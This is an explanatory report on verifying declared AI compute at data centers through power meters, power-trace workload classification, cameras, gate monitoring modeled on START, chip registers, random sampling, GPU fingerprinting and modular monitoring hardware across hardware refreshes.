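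If the only meter is at the site boundary, its reading also includes cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by its IT power, measures this overhead. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7. Suppose new cooling lowers a site's PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 while the site still draws 100 MW in total. IT power then rises from 67 to 83 MW, and if the owner also replaces H100s with GB200s, computing capacity increases by a factor of 2.2.

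An operator can exceed the formula's apparent upper limit. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip's speed rises in proportion to its clock rate but its power use does not. Power use usually rises faster, so an owner with plenty of chips can run them slowly and get more operations per watt than the specifications suggest. Chips also don't always draw their rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes an earlier study that found a gap of about 3% between actual and rated power in training and about 21% in inference. On those figures, an owner running inference could install about a quarter more servers than the ratings imply before the meter passed 100 MW. To calculate a true upper limit, a verifier would have to use the highest efficiency the chips can reach at any clock rate.

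### Why a mixed fleet gives a range

A site in the middle of a refresh contains both generations. If the verifier knows nothing about the mix, a reading of 100 MW is consistent with anything from 1.36 × 10²⁰ to 2.40 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If chip records show that GB200s use between 40% and 60% of the power, the range shrinks to 1.78–1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A better meter would hardly narrow the range further, because most of the uncertainty comes from the records.

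Scher and Thiergart propose a related check they call power accounting. The verifier calculates how much power the declared chips should use and compares that with the meter reading. An unexplained surplus suggests undeclared chips. They warn that this is difficult at a site that mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips and other processors.

A site that declares 40,000 H100s and 20,000 GB200s should draw almost exactly 100 MW at full load, on Epoch AI's figures. That estimate adds 14% for other equipment, but Epoch AI's range for this addition is zero to 35%. If the right figure is zero, the declared chips would need only 88 MW, and the other 12 MW could run about 6,700 hidden GB200s. Those would have slightly more capacity than the 16,000 H100s in Meta's Llama 3 cluster. An inspector with access to the site could remove much of this doubt by metering the network and storage equipment separately.

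Even a power reading that exactly matched the declared hardware wouldn't reveal a substitution. If the owner secretly replaced 10 MW of declared H100s with 10 MW of GB200s, the reading would stay the same, but the site would gain computing capacity equivalent to about 5,200 H100s. The verifier has to monitor the equipment itself to detect the change.

### From capacity to work done

Peak capacity does not show how many operations the hardware has performed. Baker and colleagues write that no simple method can turn outside measurements into a chip's rate of computation, since chips may run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their peak speed. They discuss three ways around this problem.

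A verifier could use power meters only to count the hours when chips were active, and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic. The run takes 2.8 million chip-hours at 50% of peak speed and 3.5 million at 40%. Assuming 40% would leave an operator who reached 50% with about 700,000 chip-hours for undeclared work, while assuming 50% would cast suspicion on an honest operator who managed only 40%. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high efficiency, and suggest giving honest operators technical help to reach it.

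The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from power use and the chips' efficiency. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares 10²⁵ operations while the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheater could claim that hidden work was such repetition. An agreement could limit repetition, but that would make training less efficient.

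The remaining approach is to check whether each chip's power use over time matches the pattern expected of the declared job. This needs fast sensors close to the chips, and a cheater might find a way to fit a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern.

All three leave errors, and the same percentage error hides more compute after a refresh. If 10% of a year's chip time at the 100 MW site went unexplained, the gap would equal about three of Meta's 54-day Llama 3 runs with H100s and about five with GB200s. Baker and colleagues conclude that off-chip methods fit best where a fairly small fraction of undeclared compute isn't a major concern. They expect this mainly in the early years of an agreement, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

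A verifier would have to redo several estimates after every refresh, even if all the meters stayed where they were.

| Estimate | Why a refresh changes it | How a verifier could redo it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip mix | Old and new chips run side by side for months | Identify chips as they arrive and leave |
| Operations per watt | New designs and new clock settings | Test sample chips at several clock rates |
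| Utilization | Engineers keep improving software for a new chip | Rerun parts of declared jobs, and repeat as the software improves |
| Cooling overhead | New pumps, and less heat going into the air | Meter cooling separately through hot and cold seasons |
| Power patterns | Different chips may draw power differently when doing the same job | Record approved jobs on the new chips |

Weather can affect computing speed as well as cooling costs. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day, an effect they link to temperature.

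### What power readings reveal about the work

The best recent measurements come from single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current-sensing coil on the power supply to one Nvidia H200, a Hopper chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The moment in each training step when the chip updates the model made training particularly easy to recognize.

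They then tried to fool it by disguising training as inference in four ways, which added 680 recordings. For each disguise, they trained a tougher detector on the other three and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and less under the other. This is encouraging, since Scher and Thiergart had expected that a state could fool such methods with little sacrifice, for example by accepting training that ran 20% slower. But the test covered only four disguises, and a government's engineers might invent many more over several years.

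*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which the operator declares that a chip is serving users but hides periods of training in between. Its recordings also come from an H200. Testing on new models doesn't show that a detector will work on new chips, so a verifier should expect to collect new recordings for Blackwell and each later generation.

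Evidence for whole buildings is much weaker. In training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle together, so a site's power should rise and fall at a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts, against a background of smaller jobs. The paper used simulated data center recordings because it had no real ones. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms, and considered the method ready only for coarse detection. A detector with a 97% success rate on five-second recordings would still mislabel about 1,400 of the site's 47,800 GB200s at any moment. Longer recordings would help if the errors were random, but less so if a particular non-training program always looked like training.

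Scher and Thiergart suggest making classification more reliable by giving inspectors temporary access to code. An inspector would read the code for an approved job while a sensor recorded the job's power use. After that, the inspector would need only the sensor to check that the power pattern still matched. Inspectors would need access to the code again whenever the work changed substantially, including at most hardware refreshes.

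Detailed readings can also reveal an operator's secrets. *Energon* (2025) found that power traces from Nvidia's A40 chips differed visibly between language models, depending on features such as the number of layers. An operator could reasonably refuse to share readings taken at short intervals but agree to share hourly totals. Baker and colleagues would let inspectors read the logs only on site, with the owner present, and let the owner take apart randomly chosen devices to look for hidden functions.

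### Cameras and gates

Cameras can reveal chip substitutions that a power meter misses. Data centers already have them for security, but a foreign verifier would want its own. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing them at the chips to show that nobody adds, removes or alters any. Baker and colleagues want the cameras to have tamper-evident casings and regular in-person inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras do. They treat cameras as a supplement to other methods, because a camera can show that someone opened a rack but not what the chips inside are computing.

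New racks or coolant pipes may block a camera's view, so inspectors would need to check every view before the new hardware starts running and add temporary cameras while the old and new hardware are both in the hall.

Monitoring at the gates depends less on what is inside the building. Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides monitor the routes by which equipment enters and leaves. They rate this as highly feasible within two years, since most of the fences and cameras already exist. Their precedent is START, the 1991 arms reduction treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency, American monitors began work in January 1995 at the gates of missile plants in Votkinsk, Russia, and Pavlograd, Ukraine. The treaty also provided for monitoring at one American site. Monitoring at Pavlograd lasted until May 1995, when the two governments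 agreed to end it, but monitoring at Votkinsk was to continue as long as the treaty was in force and the plant assembled missiles covered by the treaty.

The procedure at the gate limited what monitors could learn. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol*, monitors looked at a declared missile from outside, measured it at points their hosts chose, and then had to let it pass. When a vehicle left without a declared missile, the hosts had to satisfy the monitors that it wasn't carrying one.

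START also provided for equipment wearing out. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the monitoring equipment for each side, including television cameras, and gives the inspecting side the right to store spare parts at the site. A US Department of Defense list of later START agreements includes one that changed the equipment and how monitors used it. The two sides could therefore update the equipment at the gate without negotiating a new treaty. That would be just as useful at a data center, where the hardware passing through the gate changes every few years.

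Chips are much harder to check than missiles. A missile's size helps identify it and makes it difficult to smuggle, but a chip can fit in a bag, and its capabilities are hard to judge from its size. A data center gate would need searches of people and small packages in both directions, and the verifier would need serial numbers or signed reports to identify the chips. Traffic would also surge during upgrades. Replacing the example site's H100s over three months would each day send out about 96 eight-chip servers and bring in about seven 72-chip racks, on top of ordinary repairs.

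The precedent also shows that governments may give up such access. New START, the successor treaty, ended continuous monitoring at Votkinsk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says this worried some observers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021) describes the treaty's monitoring as less costly and complex overall than its predecessor's. An agreement that relied on a gate would need another way to track chips if one side later refused to keep the gate.

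### What to provide while the building is going up

Builders can make later monitoring much easier by leaving room for instruments, even if they don't know which ones a future agreement will require. The most useful provision is probably a simple electrical layout. All power, including power from generators and batteries, should reach the chips through a few accessible points, with separate circuits for computing and cooling. A verifier could then measure IT power directly, without guessing how much power goes to cooling. Builders should also plan for straight lengths of pipe, which many flow meters need to give accurate readings.

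Empty cable routes are also cheap to provide, and would let technicians add faster sensors without drilling through finished walls. A verifier's cables should run where both sides can see them. Inspectors also need a secure room for spare parts and records, and enough space at the loading dock to examine all the servers that arrive in a hardware refresh. If all equipment uses the same dock, one gate can replace several.

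Shielding against radio signals is the hardest provision to add later. A metal barrier has to cover the floor, walls and ceiling, with special fittings wherever a door, pipe or cable passes through, so adding one to a working room means emptying it first. A builder could shield one or two small rooms for the isolated computers that rerun a prover's work and leave the main halls unshielded.

Construction is also the best time to look for hiding places. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a facility's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Inspectors can photograph cables and pipes before walls cover them. After a later refit, they would need to repeat the work only for the parts that changed, provided they had kept the earlier record and the owner couldn't have altered the rest unseen.

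The argument that these provisions are cheap early and expensive later is based more on how data centers are built than on priced comparisons of monitored buildings. Lost computing time gives a rough idea of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that an hour on an H100 cost a large customer about $1.95 in 2024. At that price, shutting down the 100 MW site's 68,800 H100s for one day to install meters would waste $3.2 million of computing time. Sensors that clip around a cable can avoid some shutdowns, but adding circuits or pipe fittings usually requires one. An owner who didn't do this work during construction could do it during a refresh, when some equipment would be switched off anyway.

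## Keeping count of chips as they are installed, repaired, moved and retired

A power meter can't show that an owner has swapped declared chips for faster ones. To detect a swap, a verifier needs a register of every chip's owner, location and condition. Scher and Thiergart rate such a register as highly feasible within a year. Keeping it accurate is harder, because chips enter and leave a large site every day, and each movement can be recorded wrongly, by mistake or deliberately.

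### One chip's record

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a "chip-owner directory" that starts at the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023. Until a chip reached its buyer, whichever company held it would be responsible if it disappeared. On delivery, the chip's unique ID would go into the directory under the buyer's name. Someone would have to update the entry whenever the chip was damaged or resold.

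Ansari describes a similar registry that would track chips until they are destroyed, and compares it to the accounts that countries keep of nuclear material. Neither source gives a detailed procedure for the years after delivery, so the table's entries on repair and destruction are inferences.

| Step | Who reports | What identifies the chip | How the record can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Factory and packaging company | Batch number, then an ID burned into the chip | The factory records working chips as defective |
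| Shipment | Chip maker, server maker and shipper | Chip IDs linked to a server's serial number | The buyer or destination is false |
| Installation | Data center operator | ID read from the running chip, plus its rack position | Real servers leave and copies take their place |
| Repair or warranty return | Operator and repair company | IDs of the removed chip and its replacement | A repaired chip goes to another customer and nobody records it |
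| Resale | Seller and buyer | Chip ID, checked by both | Only one side reports, or the buyer is a shell company |
| Destruction | Recycler and a witness | ID read before shredding | Someone records a working chip as scrap |

The ID should belong to the chip itself. A server also has a serial number, but it is often on a label, and technicians could replace every chip in the server without changing that number.

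Ansari also mentions proposals to keep the registry on a blockchain, a shared database whose old entries are very hard to alter. This would stop an owner from changing past records, but it wouldn't ensure that the records were accurate when they were entered.

### Where records have broken

American prosecutors have described several of these breaks in smuggling cases, though courts have yet to test many of the claims. In the most elaborate case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with diverting servers to China. The servers came from Super Micro Computer, a U.S. company that builds them around Nvidia chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors."

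*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw nonworking dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also cite a recording from that December in which Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, and others use a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

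If the allegations are true, the count may still have been accurate, since there could have been 2,107 boxes in the room. Requiring a signed report from each chip would have exposed the dummies, because a nonworking copy can't produce one.

Another case shows how a record that ends at the first delivery can lose track of chips. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, of giving manufacturers false information about who would use their equipment. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterward, prosecutors say, one of Lui's partners emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. At eight chips per server, a simple sales register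 would still place 216 H100s in Malaysia.

EconoTimes reports other methods. Houston prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. In a Tampa case, the buyer on paper was a real estate firm that had never completed a deal. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China.

Investigators can also lose time because the seller holds the sales records. In 2024, the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of those sales, and it inspected Megaspeed the following month, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The government had announced no charges against Megaspeed at the time of that report. With a shared register,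 investigators could have started with a list of the chips to look for.

These are only the schemes that someone noticed, so they don't show how common diversion is or which methods work best. But they suggest a government shouldn't rely on what buyers say about themselves. The Chip Security Act would accept site inspections, sworn company statements or location signals, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A sworn statement would add little protection against someone already willing to forge export documents.

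### Tracking chips or tracking sites

A government could list data centers instead of chips, and that list would be much shorter and change more slowly. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their report at MIRI but say the views in it are their own, still recommend focusing on chips.

Scher and Thiergart's main reason is that small sites are easy to hide. A data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity. As engineers get better at training one model across several sites, a government could spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to cheat could easily pay 30% more for this arrangement.

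A list of data centers would include many buildings with no AI chips, some of which hold classified government systems. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than 20% of data center power. That share has probably risen since, but inspectors at any site would still be looking for the chips. Chips are easiest to track when they are made, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

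This argument is stronger for chips that enter the register when they are made than for chips sold before the register existed or made in a factory outside the agreement. Inspectors might find those unregistered chips only by visiting sites, which is why Shavit treats data center inspections as a second layer of assurance. The verifier can also install meters and cameras at sites. Scher and Thiergart want to monitor both chips and sites, and they think a search for secret data centers might work if it only had to find those with more than 50,000 chips.

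A later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would link the two lists by banning any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If an inspector found a more powerful group in an undeclared building, that would be a violation whatever the chips were doing.

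### A site with 100,000 chips

At a site with 100,000 chips where 9% fail each year and the owner replaces another 20% in planned refreshes, about 29,000 chips would leave each year, or 80 a day, and a similar number would arrive. Both rates are assumptions. The 9% is the rough Llama 3 figure, and the 20% corresponds to a five-year life. If only 2% of chips failed, about 60 would still leave each day, so the refresh rate matters more than the failure rate.

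If the operator updated the register once a quarter, about 7,250 chips would leave between updates. Around 80 of those would be new chips that arrived and failed within the same quarter, so they would never appear in the register. The other 7,200 or so would still be listed after they had left. The table shows how outdated the register would be just before each update, and how many chips an inspector checking 300 entries at an honest site would expect to find missing.

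| Register updated | Listed chips that have left | Share of entries | Absent chips in a check of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80 | 0.08% | 0.2 |
| Monthly | 2,400 | 2.4% | 7 |
| Quarterly | 7,200 | 7.2% | 22 |

With quarterly updates, the inspector would find about 22 missing chips, and chance would often move that number up or down by four or five. If the owner had also smuggled out 1,000 chips, the expected number would rise only to about 25, so the inspector couldn't distinguish smuggling from late updates to the records.

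Operators should record each chip movement on the day it happens, even if they submit the full list only once a quarter. They could keep the detailed log on site and send the verifier a daily hash of it, so that they couldn't change old entries undetected after learning which ones the inspector wanted to check.

A routine replacement could then work as follows. These steps are inferred from what a register needs, not from an existing standard.

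1. The operator reports the failure within a day, with the chip's ID, rack position and last signed report.
2. A technician removes the chip in view of a camera and puts it in a sealed, numbered container.
3. The technician installs a spare that is already in the register, and the verifier enrolls its key.
4. The operator changes both entries together, marking the old chip "awaiting return" and the new one "in service."
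5. The repair company confirms that the old chip has arrived, and later reports whether it repaired or destroyed it.
6. If no confirmation comes within 30 days, the entry changes to "missing" and someone investigates.

At 25 failures a day, a site that waited two weeks for new supplies would need about 350 spares. These spares are working chips outside the monitored racks, so inspectors should count them often. If each return took the full 30 days, about 740 chips would be on their way to repair at any time.

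The verifier needs the failed chips themselves because false failure reports would be hard to spot in the statistics. An owner who smuggled out 1,000 chips a year as "failures" would raise the apparent failure rate from 9% to 10%, an increase that could just as easily come from a bad batch.

Refreshes would also come in bursts. If technicians replaced 20,000 chips in a month, nearly 700 chips would leave each day, including those that failed. A verifier with only enough staff for the yearly average of 80 a day would fall behind when the record was most at risk.

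### Checking the register by sampling

Inspectors can test whether a register is reliable by checking a sample of chips. If a fraction *f* of the entries are false, *n* random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, the same formula used for network taps. At the example site, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 1,000 chips, or 1% of the total, were gone. The inspectors have to choose the chips at random, without warning the operator, and each check has to identify the chip correctly.

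Small losses are much harder to find. If only 16 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 of the site's 100,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding that any were gone. Random checks are therefore a good way to detect whether an owner is hiding the loss of many chips, but a poor way to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

Inspectors who start from the register can't find chips that aren't in it. They should also choose rack positions at random, read the chips' IDs and look them up in the register. Checking in both directions reveals missing chips as well as undeclared ones, but only at sites the inspectors know about.

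Proposals for random checks of AI chips go back at least to Shavit, who wanted inspectors to detect forbidden training runs, a more ambitious goal than verifying a list. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, about once every ten days in his example. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the saved fingerprints and look for tampering. They could detect a forbidden run from a single chip if the developer's training records didn't account for its fingerprints.

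Inspectors need to check more chips when a smaller share of an owner's chips took part in a training run. Shavit calculated that at a company with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to check 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, which used about 3 × 10²³ operations, they would need to check 24,300, because it would have involved far fewer chips.

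Faster chips make this harder because the same run needs fewer of them. If the company replaced its H100s with chips two and a half times as fast, inspectors would need to make about 1,900 checks instead of 771. Shavit estimated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI's sales figures suggest that the world's computing capacity passed that of those 10 million chips during 2026, so Shavit's estimate is already too low for detecting a run of the same size.

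Later proposals give sampling a smaller role. Shavit's method depends on proving that a developer's training records are genuine, a problem he left unsolved. Scher and Thiergart keep random inspections as a check on the register, but add cameras and perimeter controls in case owners move chips between visits. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programs, so that one can fail without undermining the others. They also separate accounting for the chips at known data centers from the search for hidden ones. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, because they doubt that inspectors could reliably tell how the owner was using them with anything less.

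### Hardware fingerprints

Someone with a laboratory and enough time might copy a chip's serial number or key to another chip. A hardware fingerprint relies instead on small, unintended manufacturing differences that nobody knows how to reproduce.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a method of fingerprinting GPUs on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. Their program makes a GPU's processing blocks race to add 1 to a shared counter, and each block records the number it reached, which shows its place in the order. Tiny physical differences make that order vary from one GPU to the next. The verifier also sends a number called a seed, which sets a pattern of delays. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so the operator can't send back an old one.

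Each GPU ran the program ten times with each of two seeds. Eight runs served as the registered fingerprints, and the other two were matched to the closest registered fingerprint. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs identified it every time.

That is a promising result for a program that needs no new hardware, but 24 chips are very few. The margin of error on the perfect score allows for mistakes 1.5% of the time, which would mean 1,500 wrong results among the example site's 100,000 chips. An owner with that many chips might also find one that closely resembled a missing chip. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they haven't shown that fingerprints stay the same over a chip's life, after transport or at different temperatures. A register would need stable fingerprints because it would compare a chip with measurements taken years earlier.

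The method was designed for location checks, but timing may be its weakest point. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If an operator made the program 1% faster, the time saved would cover a signal's extra round trip to a chip 4,350 km farther away. Fingerprints may be more useful to an inspector standing next to the server who wants to check whether the chip inside matches its record.

Even then, a fingerprint can only supplement the serial number. A chip that has failed can't run the program, so its fingerprint can't be checked before it is shredded. Tee and Happel also developed their program by trial and error on current hardware, without fully understanding the chip's internal workings, so each new generation would probably need its own version and tests.

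### Keeping the record unbroken during a refresh

In a refresh, technicians may remove old monitoring equipment at the same time as the old chips. If the new equipment then fails, the verifier loses continuity of knowledge and can no longer rely on earlier inspections. Technicians should therefore run both monitoring systems together for a time. This recommendation is an inference, since the main proposals do not point to any published procedure for doing this at an AI data center under international monitoring.

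The verifier would first test the new instruments on chips that the old ones already cover. If the two systems give different results for the same chips, engineers can find the fault before anything moves. The operator would then replace the site's chips one zone at a time, perhaps in 20 zones of 5,000 chips each. Inspectors would check each zone's chip list before work began there. The old monitoring would keep running in that zone until every old chip had a recorded destination and the new system had worked for an agreed period, such as a month.

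At the end, both parties would sign a closing record for the zone. It would list the chips removed, their replacements and the final readings from the old instruments. While both systems were running, some chips would appear in two sets of records, so the parties would need to agree in advance which set counted toward the total.

Dividing a site into zones limits how many chips need to be re-examined if the record is broken. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 full inspections a year, one inspector would need five years to examine every chip in a zone of 5,000, but 100 years to examine the whole site. Reading only the chips' IDs would be much faster. Fully inspecting a random sample of 300 chips would take one inspector less than four months, but would give weaker assurance than an unbroken record.

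Some buildings don't have the space or power to run old and new racks side by side. The cameras, gate checks and register can still overlap, as long as the verifier doesn't replace all of them on the same day as the chips.

### Resale, retirement and destruction

Owners have a good reason not to destroy working chips. On Epoch AI's price assumptions, an H100 would still be worth about $4,200 after five years. At that price, the 20,000 chips the example site retires each year would be worth about $84 million. Most would probably go to another data center or a dealer, so the register has to treat retirement from one site as a move until someone shows otherwise.

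Both the seller and the buyer would need to report a resale. The seller could remain responsible for a chip until the chip had sent a signed report from the buyer's declared site, much as Shavit would hold the latest company in the supply chain responsible for a missing chip. This would give sellers a reason to check their customers carefully. In the Los Angeles case, the rule would have required signed reports from 216 chips in Malaysia. The buyer could still move the chips afterward, so the register would also need later checks.

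The duty to report shouldn't depend on the size of the sale. Shavit would consider exempting individuals who buy data center chips, as long as they remained a small part of the market. But a dealer could split 20,000 retired H100s into lots of 15 and sell them to more than 1,300 buyers, each of whom would be below MIRI's limit. Someone could then buy the lots one by one and bring the chips back together.

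When chips really are scrap, a witness should record each ID and watch the recycler destroy the processor as well as the board around it. The verifier could also test a random sample of the chips that owners had declared dead. If 10% of them still worked, testing 30 would give a 96% chance of finding at least one working chip.

The register should keep an entry for every chip, including those destroyed. The number of chips made should always equal the total in service, in storage, in transit, under repair, destroyed or missing. If owners deleted the entries for retired chips, nobody could check this total, and a retired chip that later turned up elsewhere would look like one that had never been registered.

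Even careful owners will lose track of some chips. If the owner of the example site couldn't account for 2% of the chips that left, 580 would go missing every year, enough for 36 groups of 16. Shavit proposes that the verifier investigate when one owner loses a large number of chips or reports them destroyed beyond recognition. But 580 a year is only one or two a day, so an agreement would also need to limit each owner's total losses over a year.

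## Separating the parts that stay from the parts that are replaced

A refresh replaces some monitoring equipment along with the chips, and how much depends on how the designers divided the system. If a sensor, the processor that reads it and the software that evaluates the readings form one product built for one server, a new server may need a whole new product. If they are separate parts connected through agreed interfaces, engineers can change one and keep the others. An interface covers everything two parts must share to work together, such as the shape of a connector, its voltages and the format of the messages. A standard wall socket, for example, lets a manufacturer redesign a kettle without any change to the wiring of the house.

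The modular systems proposed for AI monitoring are still designs, so the best working example comes from ordinary server management.

### A management card that fits different servers

Nearly every server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that lets operators manage the machine remotely. It turns the power on and off, reads sensors, updates firmware and logs errors. Makers traditionally put it on the motherboard, the server's main circuit board. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes open hardware designs, wrote a standard for moving the BMC to a separate card, the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). The card can also hold a root of trust that checks the server's firmware.

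Putting the baseboard management controller (BMC) on a separate card was partly a way to cut costs, as Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) explains. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, designed its card with Lenovo. Faster memory and data links require motherboards with more layers and more expensive materials, which the BMC doesn't need. Cloudflare's new motherboard needed at least 14 layers, but the management card needed only 8 or 10.

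The separate card also makes upgrades easier. Cloudflare says that developers can reuse a card from the previous server generation if the management and security requirements haven't changed, or replace the card without redesigning the motherboard. *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives the full design, which uses under 20 watts and should work across several generations of server. These are the designers' accounts of what the card allows. Figures on how many cards operators have moved to newer servers would be better evidence.

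One card can serve different servers because revision 2.0 of the standard combines many slow control signals into a single link, with a programmable chip at each end to pack and unpack them. Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a card read an Intel server's temperature sensors and controlled its fans over such a link. The engineers had to write a configuration for the chips at both ends. In a more automatic version, the motherboard stores a file describing its parts and wiring, and the card uses the file to configure itself before the server starts. A monitoring device could work the same way, so a new server model would need a new description file but no new device.

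In an older report, the trade magazine Electronic Design listed Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft as adopters of the standard.

 

*Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) describes a card from another maker, Axiado. Lenovo's *Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) replacement* gives technicians instructions for removing and installing a DC-SCM. Flex (2025) offers separate models for revisions 2.0 and 2.1. Revision 2.0 was in use by May 2023, so the interface changed in under two and a half years. The change may have been modest, since Antmicro's test board works with cards built to any 2.x revision.

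AI servers follow the standard only loosely. Petrie and Aarne report that the management card in Nvidia's NVL72 rack has the same electrical interface as a DC-SCM but is slightly smaller, because Nvidia wanted a denser design. A monitor built on a standard card would probably work there electrically, but its board would need a redesign to fit.

The interface is also slow, which helps explain why it can stay the same for so long. The BMC on Cloudflare's card has a one-lane data link that carries about half a gigabyte a second. At that speed, copying the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100 would take almost three minutes, and the chip would have overwritten much of it by then. Such a card could collect power readings or signed reports, but it couldn't follow a computation as it happened. A monitor that did so would need one of the server's fastest links, and engineers change those most often.

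### Common formats for identity and evidence

A server contains parts from many makers, and a verifier has to be able to identify every part, including replacements. According to an Open Compute Project design document, servers had no standard, open and automated way to check things such as whether a network adapter still ran its maker's original firmware. The project's security model requires a way to measure and attest every component in a system.

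Three standards cover different parts of this job. Caliptra is an open root-of-trust design that companies can build into their own chips. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) defines the messages one component uses to request another's certificates and signed firmware measurements. In RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), an architecture the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, a device produces evidence, a service compares it with reference values, and another party relies on the result.

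The Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* specifies SPDM version 1.2.1 or later for attestation. Setting a minimum version lets makers adopt newer versions without waiting for a new rule. A monitoring agreement could also set a minimum, as long as someone raised it when an old version became unsafe.

When parts use common formats, a replacement from a different maker can respond to the same request as the old part. But none of the three standards defines how to report that a chip performed 10²⁵ operations for a particular training run.

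Petrie and Aarne propose a language that would fill part of this gap. Developers would describe a job as a series of simple operations on blocks of memory, and the checking software would work from that description. AI chips perform fairly few types of operation, so the list of operations could stay short. A new chip would need a new tool to translate its instructions into the language, but the rules for judging a job could stay the same. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the language and checking system would take about 20 person-years of work, and the translation tools about 4.

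### When a modular system is cheaper

Suppose a building lasts *T* years and its owner replaces the computing equipment every *L* years. The building then houses *T*/*L* generations of equipment. A fixed monitoring system, designed as a single product for one generation, costs *M* each time. A modular system costs *B* once, for the lasting parts and their interfaces. Each generation then adds *m* for new parts and *q* for retesting the combination. The total costs are

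$$\text{fixed} = M\,\frac{T}{L} \qquad\qquad \text{modular} = B + (m+q)\,\frac{T}{L}$$

The modular system is cheaper when

$$M-m-q > \frac{B\,L}{T}$$

The left side is the saving in each generation, and the right side is that generation's share of the one-time cost.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula: *M* = 100, *B* = 120, *m* = 40 and *q* = 15.

| Generations in the building | Fixed system | Modular system |
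|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 175 |
| 2 | 200 | 230 |
| 3 | 300 | 285 |
| 4 | 400 | 340 |

In a building that lasts 20 years, replacing equipment every 5 years means four generations of equipment, and the modular system costs 340, compared with 400 for a non-modular one. With replacement every 10 years there are only two generations, and the modular system is more expensive, at 230 compared with 200. The two systems cost the same if equipment is replaced every 7.5 years.

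The choice between the fixed and modular systems therefore depends partly on how long data centers last, which is disputed. With six-year equipment and the same costs, the fixed system would cost less in a building that lasted 11 years (about 183, against 221 for the modular system), while the modular system would cost less in one that lasted 25 years (about 349, against 417 for the fixed system).

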